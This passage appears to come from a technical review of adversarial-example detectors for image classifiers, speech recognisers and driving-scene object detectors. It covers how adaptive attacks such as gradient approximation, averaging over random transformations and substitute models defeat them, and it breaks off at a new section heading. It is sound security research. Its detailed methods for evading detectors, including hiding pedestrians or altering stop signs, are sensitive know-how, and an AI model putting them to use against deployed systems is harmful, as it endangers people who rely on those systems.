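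*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that the choice of transformation depends on the attack. It tested filters and movements against FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet photographs, and none detected all three reliably. A neural network that combined the scores from nine transformations did significantly better than any single one. Like the detector of Tian and colleagues, the network needed adversarial examples for training, 480 from each attack, whereas feature squeezing needs none because it just takes the maximum score.

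## Comparing several models, several tasks, or parts of one recording (2017 to 2026)

Every filter damages the input slightly, which causes false alarms. A defender can instead leave the input unchanged and compare the model's output with that of a second model for the same task, hoping that a perturbation tuned to the first model has little effect on the second. False alarms then come from benign inputs for which the two models give different outputs.

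### Random variations on one network

The cheapest second model is an altered copy of the first. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left it on and ran each picture through the network 50 times. Each run uses a different random sub-network. With ŷᵢ for the vector of class probabilities in run i and T for the number of runs, the score is the variance of the outputs:

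U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ((1/T) Σ ŷᵢ)ᵀ((1/T) Σ ŷᵢ).

If four runs assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, and "dog" the rest, the score is 0.25. If all four assign 0.9 to "cat", the score is 0.

This works on some attacks and fails badly on others. When Feinman and colleagues ran BIM on CIFAR-10 and stopped as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the adversarial pictures had a higher variance than their originals. When they let the attack continue well past that point, only 4.0% did, because the extra steps had pushed the pictures so far into the wrong class that the sub-networks agreed on the wrong label.

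Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second measure, a density estimate of how close the network's internal features for a picture lie to those of training pictures with the predicted label. For 98.8% of the adversarial pictures from the longer attack, this density was lower than for the original picture. A small classifier combining the two measures reached a ROC-AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It had to separate adversarial pictures from both clean and randomly noised ones, which is harder than the usual test. However, it needed adversarial examples for training. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), which applies the variance score to brain signals, cites a comparison of ten defences in which this combination was the most robust against optimisation-based white-box attacks.

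Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, altered the network's weights. Mutation testing comes from software engineering, where programmers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. The most effective of their four kinds of mutation flips the sign of the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons. They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original network's accuracy, and scored each input by the share of mutants that label it differently from the original network.

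On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the neurons flipped, mutants changed the label of a correctly classified clean picture about 5% of the time. For adversarial pictures, the average ranged from 22% to 48%, depending on the attack. Wang and colleagues argue that most attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes, and that each mutation moves this boundary slightly. If so, attacks that go further past the boundary should be harder to detect, as the longer BIM attack was for dropout.

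Running hundreds of mutants on every input would be slow, so Wang and colleagues used a sequential test that stops once the evidence is strong enough. After n mutants, z of which changed the label, it computes the ratio

p₁^z (1 − p₁)^(n−z) / [p₀^z (1 − p₀)^(n−z)],

where p₀ lies slightly above the threshold for the label change rate and p₁ slightly below it. A low ratio triggers an alarm and a high one clears the input. With their CIFAR-10 settings the threshold is about 6%, so each changed label multiplies the ratio by about 0.82 and each unchanged label by about 1.013. Fifteen changed labels in a row are enough for an alarm. Clearing an input takes more than 230 mutants even if none of them changes the label, so the clean inputs that make up nearly all ordinary traffic are also the most expensive to check.

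The test detected 96.4% of adversarial pictures on MNIST, after 74 mutants on average, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, after 86. It also flagged 10.3% of clean pictures on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. These figures leave out clean pictures that the network misclassifies, which Wang and colleagues count as adversarial. On CIFAR-10, mutants changed the label of such pictures 32% of the time, about as often as for Carlini-Wagner examples (34%). Flagging both kinds is useful if the system treats every likely error the same way, but an operator looking for attackers would get many alarms about ordinary mistakes.

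A forerunner, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), randomly mutated the input instead of the model. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, mutating the model worked better on Carlini-Wagner examples, with a ROC-AUC of 0.926 against 0.839 for mutating the input. Mutating the input worked slightly better on FGSM examples, with 0.910 against 0.896.

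### Ensembles and shared mistakes

Separately trained models usually differ more than mutants of one network do. In an ensemble of specialists, a generalist classifier covers every class and each specialist covers only some, such as classes that attacks tend to confuse. The generalist and every specialist that covers "cat" should recognise a clean picture of a cat. An attacker who wants the label "dog" has to fool the generalist and every specialist that covers "dog", and the system can reject pictures on which these classifiers disagree. But adaptive attackers defeated this design, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) repeats the broader lesson that ensembles of weak defences still appear weak.

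Transferability limits all these detectors. Agreement between models is evidence of a correct answer only if they tend to make different mistakes. If one perturbation makes every member of the ensemble answer "dog", the score is zero and the detector accepts the input.

Even so, a detector is harder to fool than a majority vote. In one example in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019), a majority vote on a handwritten zero failed under two of six attacks because most of the classifiers were wrong. A detector could still have flagged that digit if a single classifier had disagreed with the others. To evade a detector, the attacker also needs the models to give the same wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues' transfer rates of 2% to 87% on MNIST count any wrong label as an error, so they overstate how often two models would agree on one.

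Defenders can try to reduce transfer when they train the ensemble. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) adds a term to the training objective that rewards members for making different predictions. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if this reduces transfer, black-box attacks that use a substitute model should stop working. White-box attackers do not need transfer, because they can add up the losses of all the members and search for one perturbation that fools them all.

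### Speech: the first half of a recording

A speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, so an attacker who wants a particular command has to control a long sequence of outputs, and the defender has more to compare. The usual measure of the difference between two transcripts is the word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The character error rate is the same measure applied to characters.

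The detector in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) transcribes the first part of a recording alone, usually the first half. It then transcribes the whole recording, cuts that transcript to the same length as the first, and compares the two. Later detectors for forecasting models similarly compare forecasts made from subsampled series.

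In one of their examples, the full transcript of a clean recording began "then good bye said the rats", and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps", so one word in six differs. An attacked recording produced "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half gave "he goes cancer", so none of the first three words match. The recogniser uses context from the whole recording, and the attacker had tuned the perturbation with all of it present.

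Yang and colleagues tested this on DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, with 50 recordings from each of two collections. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech, the ROC-AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. A neural network they trained directly on clean and adversarial recordings scored only 0.712 and 0.645. The test also detected all their examples from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music.

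They then tried three adaptive attacks. One perturbed only the first part of the recording and succeeded 2% of the time. Another attacked the two parts separately and joined them, but this failed because joining changed the transcript. The most effective searched for a perturbation that made the whole recording transcribe as the target sentence and the first half transcribe as the matching part of that sentence. When attacker and defender both used the first half, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.607, not far above guessing. It went back up to 0.957 when the defender used the first two thirds instead.

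Yang and colleagues concluded that a defender who picks the cut at random is safe, although in their own tests an attacker who prepared for cuts at one half, two thirds and three quarters reduced the ROC-AUC against a random cut to 0.785. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later re-examined the test using an attack that covered several cuts at once. According to *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), this attack fooled the detector every time with very little extra perturbation. The random cut made the attacker's search harder, but the attacker could still prepare for enough cuts in advance.

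### Speech: several recognisers

In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) compared the outputs of different speech recognisers on the same recording. Multiversion programming is an old method for making software reliable, in which several teams write the same program independently so that a flaw in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. The recogniser under attack was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and the other three were DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and the commercial services of Google and Amazon.

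The detector converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so different spellings of similar sounds count as similar. It then measures how closely the target's transcript matches each of the others and passes the similarity scores to a small trained classifier. In one example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't". DeepSpeech 0.1.0 outputs the attacker's phrase "A sight for sore eyes", version 0.1.1 outputs "I wish you live", and both commercial services transcribe the sentence correctly.

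On 2,400 clean and 2,400 adversarial recordings, the detector with all three extra recognisers was 99.88% accurate, with 0.04% false positives and 0.21% misses. With only one of them, accuracy was still between 98.92% and 99.71%. But the extra recogniser has to work well on clean speech. With Kaldi, which made more errors there, detection accuracy fell below 80%.

These figures depend on how poorly the attacks transferred. The attacker had made every example for DeepSpeech 0.1.0 alone, and most failed even on the next minor version of the same program. Zeng and colleagues contrasted this with images, where one method produced targeted examples that transferred to three other classifiers 40%, 24% and 11% of the time. They tried to make transferable speech examples by attacking one recogniser and then starting an attack on another from the result, but none transferred. This was a weak test,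 because the second attack could undo the first. An attacker with access to both models would search for an example that fools both at once.

They did prepare for attacks that fool several recognisers, by simulating the similarity scores without having the recordings. This was possible because a recording that fools two recognisers should produce a similarity score as high as clean speech does. The ordinary detector caught only 30% of simulated attacks that fooled both versions of DeepSpeech and Amazon's service but not Google's. After training on simulated attacks that fooled any three of the four recognisers, the detector was 97.22% accurate on attacks of this kind, though false positives rose to 3.47%. It still relied on at least one recogniser transcribing the sentence correctly.

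Soon afterwards, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) presented black-box attacks that transfer between speech recognisers. Hussain and colleagues describe another transferable attack, Devil's Whisper, which used substitute models to hide commands in music. When the music was played through loudspeakers, 98% of the target commands worked on devices such as Google Home and Amazon Alexa, although volume, distance and the brand of speaker could make the attack fail. Zeng and colleagues' near-perfect figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work against transferable attacks.

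### Speech: transforming the audio

Hussain and colleagues returned to the method of feature squeezing, applied to sound. WaveGuard transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and flags it if the character error rate between the transcripts exceeds a threshold. They compared five transformations:

- lowering the sampling rate and restoring it by interpolation;
- rounding each sample to 6 bits;
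- quietening very low and very high frequencies;
- reducing the sound to a Mel spectrogram, a coarse record of how loud each band of pitch is over time, and rebuilding the audio from it;
- linear predictive coding (LPC), which describes short stretches of speech as a filter modelled on the human vocal tract and rebuilds the audio from the filter settings and random noise.

Both rebuilding methods keep roughly what a listener needs to understand speech and discard much of the rest. A perturbation has to change the pitch pattern or the vocal-tract filter settings to survive the rebuilding, which makes it harder to hide.

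The five performed similarly on the static tests. Each detected at least 95% of targeted examples, including ones designed to survive playback in a room. Detection fell to between 83% and 92% for a universal perturbation, a fixed noise that garbles the transcript of any recording instead of producing a chosen sentence. A garbled transcript is closer to the original than a planted command is, so there is less disagreement to detect.

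The adaptive attacker knew the defence fully and searched for a perturbation that produced the target sentence both before and after the transformation. Where the transformation had no usable gradient, Hussain and colleagues substituted an approximate one. They initially limited the perturbation to 500 on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. The last column gives the average peak of the final perturbations. Against an undefended recogniser, the attack needed an average peak of only 81.

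| Transformation | ROC-AUC, static targeted attack | ROC-AUC, adaptive attack | Peak of adaptive perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 |
| Frequency filter | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 500 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 500 |

The first three detectors did worse than guessing because the attacker had optimized the recordings to give matching transcripts before and after the transformation. Transcripts of clean recordings vary slightly after any transformation, so they matched less closely than those of attacked recordings. Yang and colleagues had already found that adaptive attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against rounding, smoothing and a lower sampling rate when the defender used these transformations for purification.

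The Mel spectrogram and LPC were much harder to defeat. To push their ROC-AUC below 0.5, the attacker needed noise with peaks above 2,000, which was only 15 to 17 decibels quieter than the speech. The background noise of a quiet room is about 31 decibels quieter than a person talking, so a listener would notice the added noise. This is the best result against an adaptive attacker among the speech detectors here, but it comes from 100 recordings and one attack algorithm with 5,000 steps. Rebuilding a waveform from a spectrogram is also hard to optimise through, so a better search might succeed with quieter noise.

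Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is inherently harder to attack than images, because both transcripts must match the target at every time step instead of agreeing on one label. That is plausible for long commands, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the attacker beat the frequency filter with a peak of 92, barely more than was needed with no defence.

### Agreement within a scene

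Some objects are more likely than others to appear together in a street scene. A stop sign often stands near a stop line or a zebra crossing, while a speed limit sign usually does not. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of context to detect adversarial inputs to Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each one.

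An added network passes information between the regions, and between each region and the whole scene. For each region, it records the visual features and a set of numbers that control how much information the region takes in from elsewhere, which Li and colleagues together call a context profile. They trained a separate autoencoder for each class on clean profiles of that class. If the system labels a stop sign "speed limit", the autoencoder for speed limit signs receives a profile unlike those it was trained on and reconstructs it badly. The large error triggers the alarm.

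The attacker in their experiments knew Faster R-CNN's parameters and training data, and could perturb one object or one patch of background to change an object's label, hide an object or make one appear. Their method detected these attacks with a ROC-AUC of 0.869 to 0.989 on two standard collections of photographs, whether the attacker used faint digital noise or simulated stickers. Feature squeezing, which Li and colleagues adapted to work on single regions, scored between 0.540 and 0.779.

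They also tested 1,000 stop signs that an attack had made Faster R-CNN misclassify. The table shows the share that each method detected at three false positive rates:

| Method | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Region features only | 33% | 64% | 83% |
| Region features and relations | 54% | 74% | 89% |

The middle row, which leaves out the explicit relations between regions, already shows most of the improvement. Its features still include some context, because the features a deep network computes for a region also depend on the surroundings. The relations matter most at the strictest setting. Strict settings are necessary here because the false positive rate applies to each region. If a picture had 100 regions and errors were independent, a rate of 1% would flag 63% of clean pictures, and even 0.1% would flag nearly 10%.

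The attacker targeted Faster R-CNN and not the context detector, so these results apply to a static attacker. The attack was also limited to one object, and someone who could perturb the whole picture might change the stop line and the crossing along with the sign.

### Agreement between tasks

Self-driving systems often run several vision models on the same camera picture. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared object detection, which draws a labelled box around each object, with instance segmentation, which also traces its outline. A box and an outline count as a match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example by 50%. With m matches among N_det boxes and N_seg outlines, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of m/N_det and m/N_seg, which simplifies to

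C = 2m / (N_det + N_seg).

Ten boxes and eight outlines with six matches give C = 12/18, or 0.67. A low score triggers the alarm.

Chen and colleagues paired six detection models with five segmentation models and attacked each of the eleven with PGD at ε = 16/255, using 1,000 driving scenes. The attacker had full access to the targeted model. All 30 pairs had a ROC-AUC above 0.85, most exceeded 0.95, and the best reached 0.999.

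The best pairs were the most similar ones, built on the same type of feature extractor, even though attacks transferred between them. An attack on one detection model cut its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 30.2 to 0.18, and also cut that of a similar segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models reported different numbers and kinds of nonexistent objects, since PGD was set up only to maximise errors, not to make them match.

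Chen and colleagues therefore tried an attack on both models at once, and an adaptive attack that also rewarded similar outputs:

| | Precision, detection | Precision, segmentation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on detection | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive attack | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

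The adaptive attack raised consistency while doing slightly less damage, but the ROC-AUC was still 0.95 when the attack gave nearly all its weight to matching the outputs. Its similarity measure used the models' provisional proposals rather than their final boxes, so it only approximated the score that the attacker needed to raise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it could be improved.

The detector also worked in a road test. A printed stop sign fooled the detection model at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still recognised it, and the system logged an alarm.

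A more selective attacker could be much harder to catch. All the digital attacks were designed to cause as many errors as possible across the picture, but someone who wants a crash may need to hide only one pedestrian. Suppose both models correctly find ten objects, and the attacker hides the same one, a pedestrian, from both. The nine remaining boxes match the nine remaining outlines, so C stays at 1. If the attack hides the pedestrian from only the detection model, C is 18/19, or about 0.95, which is still higher than the average for clean pictures.

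## Attackers who know about the detector (2017 to 2018)

An attacker who knows about a consistency test has to find an input x′ that meets three conditions:

C(x′) ≠ y, Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε and s(x′) ≤ τ.

The third condition, a low consistency score, leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, but tests against static attacks don't measure how many remain. A static attack picks one input that fools the model, without regard to its consistency score, and the detection rate is the fraction of these inputs that score above τ. The detector is secure only if no input near x meets all three conditions.

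To look for one, the attacker turns the third condition into a penalty and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′) + d · max(s(x′) − τ, 0),

where ℓ falls to zero once the model gives the wrong label, and c and d weight the two penalties.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers should always assume an attacker who knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. The attacker then knows the possible transformations but not which one the detector will use.

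### Feature squeezing and two other combinations

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation to attack up to 100 pictures per dataset and measured how much they had to change each picture.

The median filter was easy to include in the optimisation. Rounding was harder because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the optimiser has no direction to follow. To get around this, He and colleagues ran the optimiser on the model without rounding and checked after every step whether the rounded picture also fooled the model. They repeated this from random starting points and kept the successful picture closest to the original.

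They found an adversarial version of every picture against every defence in this table, which gives the mean L2 distances:

| Defence | Dataset | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit rounding | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| 3×3 median filter | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| 1-bit rounding and 2×2 median, as a detector | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Ensemble of specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
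| 3-bit rounding | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median filter | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| 3-bit rounding and 2×2 median, as a detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |

Rounding the pixels of digit images to 1 bit made the attack noticeably harder. An L2 distance of 3.86 is equivalent to turning about 15 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, compared with two pixels for 1.38. At 2 bits, the distance was only 1.69, so almost none of the benefit remained. The median filter, which provided nearly all the benefit in the static tests on CIFAR-10, did not make the attack any harder. A distance of 0.205 on a CIFAR-10 picture is a typical change of less than one brightness level per value. On MNIST, a larger 5×5 filter even made the attack easier, with a distance of 0.612.

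The combined detector compared the model's outputs on the original, rounded and smoothed versions of a picture, and flagged the picture if the largest L1 distance between any two outputs was more than 0.3076. On MNIST this distance averaged 0.209 for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.168 for adversarial examples and 0.225 for clean pictures, so the outputs were more consistent on average for the adversarial examples.

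Oddly, attackers could evade the CIFAR-10 detector with smaller changes to the image than they needed to evade rounding alone (0.601 against 0.945). One possible reason is that the attack on rounding relied on luck and missed adversarial examples closer to the original image. Another is that rounding can change the label of an image right on the boundary between two classes while changing its probabilities too little to exceed a loose detection threshold.

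He and colleagues attacked the ensemble of specialists by adding up the losses of the generalist and every specialist that covered the target class. The ensemble unanimously mislabeled the resulting pictures. They reported that these pictures were 81% farther from the originals than the baseline of 1.38, but this probably overstates the protection, because the ensemble attack was targeted and the baseline appears to come from an untargeted one.

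They also combined three unrelated CIFAR-10 detectors and flagged a picture if any of the three did. Two were neural networks trained on adversarial examples, and the third was Feinman and colleagues' density measure. Evading all three raised the mean distance from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see. Examples made to evade one of the trained networks also evaded the density measure 92% to 96% of the time, so the density measure added very little to the combination. Examples made to evade the density measure evaded that network only 18% to 21% of the time.

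### The reply, and how much it proves

Xu and colleagues answered by running the same attack on their final MNIST detector, which used a more accurate classifier and a far stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). With no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded on 68% of pictures when untargeted, 44% when aimed at the next class and 24% when aimed at the least likely class. The successful examples were badly distorted, with the most-changed pixel moving by 0.79 to 0.89 on average, on a scale of 0 to 1. When Xu and colleagues clipped the perturbations to ε = 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%, respectively.

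They then made the rounding unpredictable by drawing the cutoff from a normal distribution around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0625. Without a limit on the perturbation, the attack's success rates fell to 17.0%, 16.2% and 7.6%. An attacker who optimised against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised these rates to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%, with even larger perturbations.

Success rates for attacks with no limit on the perturbation are weak evidence about the detector. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that such an attack should always succeed, so a lower rate means that the attack is weak. Here, an attacker who wants the label "7" could replace the picture with an ordinary handwritten 7. The classifier would label it "7" before and after squeezing, and the detector accepts about 96% of clean digits. The 24% success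 rate therefore reflects how well the attack searched. The results with random cutoffs also suggest this, since the better attack reached 28.5% on the least likely class, more than the original attack reached against a fixed cutoff. Xu and colleagues also said that success without a limit was not a useful measure of robustness.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the general point formally. The true adversarial risk L is the average worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues' training method tries to minimise. An experiment instead measures the loss at whatever input x′_A a particular attack A finds,

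L_A = E[ loss(x′_A, y) ].

L_A cannot exceed L. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between them the model's obscurity to that attack. An attack's failure therefore gives only an upper bound on security, and a better attack can lower it.

The test at ε = 0.3 was not a hard one, because the attack minimises L2 distance and so can favour large changes to a few pixels, which clipping then cuts back. An attack that stayed within the limit throughout its search should do better. But the detector should still give some real protection, because rounding to 1 bit removes a change of 0.3 from nearly black or white pixels, and the classifier will usually still read the rounded digit correctly. To pass the detector, the unrounded digit would then have to produce nearly the same output, which would also be correct.

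This argument doesn't apply to colour pictures, whose pixels take values across the whole range. Xu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on MNIST, because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack code.

### Stronger settings of ordinary attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, raised the strength settings of existing attacks without targeting the detector. They used the same classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence parameter κ, which sets how far the target class's raw score must exceed that of every other class. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10. At higher values, the classifier favours the wrong class by a wider margin, so a light filter is less likely to restore the correct label.

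On CIFAR-10 the L2 version of the attack gave these results:

| κ | Success, untargeted | Success, least likely class | Largest pixel change, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 6% | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96% | 94% | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 0.243 |

Even at κ = 10, the untargeted attack beat the detector on nearly a third of pictures. Xu and colleagues had tested only targeted versions of this attack. BIM did better, succeeding on every picture with a largest change of 0.070, or about 18 brightness levels. Its targeted versions needed a largest change of about 0.30.

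Sharma and Chen also reached 97% to 100% on MNIST, using an attack that combines L1 and L2 distance. But those examples changed at least one pixel by more than 0.97 on average, and even BIM needed 0.9. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated limits. By that standard, the MNIST result doesn't contradict the figures at ε = 0.3. The CIFAR-10 result is more damaging, because Sharma and Chen judged the changes hard to see and the attacker needed no knowledge of the detector.

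### Ten other detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They tested each against attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its parameters, and attackers who knew everything. Six of the ten did much worse than expected even against attackers who didn't know about the detector. Against attackers who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

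The simplest of the ten blurred each picture by averaging 3×3 blocks of pixels. This undid 80% of low-confidence examples from a static Carlini-Wagner attack, and a static attacker needed perturbations about three times as large to survive the blur. But averaging is equivalent to adding a layer at the start of the network. When Carlini and Wagner included that layer in the optimisation, the attack no longer needed larger perturbations.

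Feinman and colleagues' dropout test resisted attack best. It detected 75% of static Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack added the test's variance score to the attack objective, but the test still caught 60% of the resulting examples. They attributed this failure to their objective, which computed the variance from probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, so no single weighting worked.

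They then stopped minimizing the variance directly. Instead, they sampled networks with different units switched off and searched for a picture that all of them gave the same wrong label, since the variance is low when the networks agree. This succeeded 98% of the time. The mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, enough for people to begin to notice the change, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which is still too small to notice. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for later work.

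Several detectors worked on MNIST for reasons specific to that dataset. One looked for unusual values in a statistical summary of the pixels, which worked because the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always exactly 0 and existing attacks changed them slightly. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between adversarial and normal pictures. Feinman and colleagues' density measure increased the size of the change an attacker needed on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.81. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of adversarial pictures had a higher density than their originals, so they looked more normal.

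Carlini and Wagner included the static attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. In a later guide, Carlini and colleagues regret not making this explicit and ask researchers not to cite the earlier study to justify testing against static attackers.

### MagNet's secret autoencoders

Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker would know the classifier and that MagNet was in use, but would not have the autoencoders. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet would withstand an attacker who had all of its parameters.

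The attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* gets around this by training 32 substitute autoencoders of the same type. The attacker searches for a picture that gets the target label after passing through any one of them and triggers none of the corresponding detectors. To leave a safety margin, the attacker sets these detectors to flag 1% of clean pictures, while the defence's detectors flag 0.1%. The attacker then sends the pictures to a defence with 16 different autoencoders.

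The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST pictures, with a mean L2 distance of 2.25, compared with 1.64 for the undefended classifier. It succeeded on all CIFAR-10 pictures, with a mean distance of 0.45, compared with 0.30. Choosing an autoencoder at random gave the defender little protection because the autoencoders were too similar. They had all learned the same task from the same kind of data, so a picture that fooled 32 of them usually fooled the next one too.

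### Why rounding and randomness mislead an attack

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can make the gradient useless while leaving the adversarial examples in place:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random, so a single run points in an unreliable direction.
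- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as defences that run a network repeatedly to clean the picture.

Rounding to 3 bits shows the first problem. Raising a pixel from 0.45 to 0.46 leaves it at 3/7, so its gradient is zero. Raising it to 0.51 changes the rounded value to 4/7, but the gradient gives no sign of this. Over larger steps, though, the rounded value rises at about the same rate as the original. Athalye and colleagues therefore run the picture through the real transformation but pretend, when computing the gradient, that the transformation did nothing:

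∇ₓ f(T(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at T(x).

They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The method replaces the chance finds that He and colleagues relied on with a directed search.

For random defences, the attacker averages over the randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, to make adversarial objects that work from many angles. The attacker minimises

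E over T of [ ℓ(T(x′)) ],

the average loss across the possible transformations, by drawing a few of them at every step and averaging their gradients. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, noise and brightness changes. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. They also printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern made the classifier label it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only two. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation, so randomness does cost the attacker something, as it did with dropout.

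An attacker can use the method directly against a consistency test by including the unaltered picture among the transformations. When the model gives every version the same wrong label with high confidence, the score is close to zero whichever transformation the detector draws.

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attackers, and gave no mathematical guarantee for any of them. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

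Uesato and colleagues independently reached similar results without using gradients. Their attack makes two copies of the picture, adding a small random pattern to one and subtracting it from the other, and compares the losses. It averages many of these comparisons to estimate a direction in which to change the picture. The table shows accuracy on attacked pictures in the original evaluation and under the new attack. The starting figures differ because the two teams used different test conditions.

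| Defence | Athalye and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters, including JPEG compression and rounding | over 60%, then 0% | 15%, then 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8%, then 0.0% | 36%, then under 1% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more probable ones | 46%, then 9% | 75%, then under 10% |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over all its random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, changing each pixel by at most 0.031 and counting it as a success only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which does not hide gradients, kept its accuracy of about 47% under attack.

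These were mostly purification defences, but one of the nine papers proposed recognising adversarial inputs from the distances between a picture's internal features and those of its neighbours. The paper reported an adaptive attack that never succeeded, which Athalye and colleagues took as a sign that the optimiser was stuck. They made high-confidence adversarial examples without considering the detector, and it accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean pictures.

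Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of misleading gradients. For example, single-step attacks may beat iterative ones, black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Some defences with misleading gradients show none of these signs, but researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warned of this problem in networks that add random noise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that wasn't built around it.

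## Tests based on random noise and on nearness to a decision boundary (2018 to 2026)

Several later defences relied on randomness, as Carlini and Wagner had suggested after attacking the dropout test. Some add random noise to the input and measure how the class scores move. One of these also measures how far the input lies from a decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. Others send the input through a random sequence of transformations. By this time most developers tested their defences against attackers who knew about them, but often used attacks that were too weak.

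### How noise shifts the class scores

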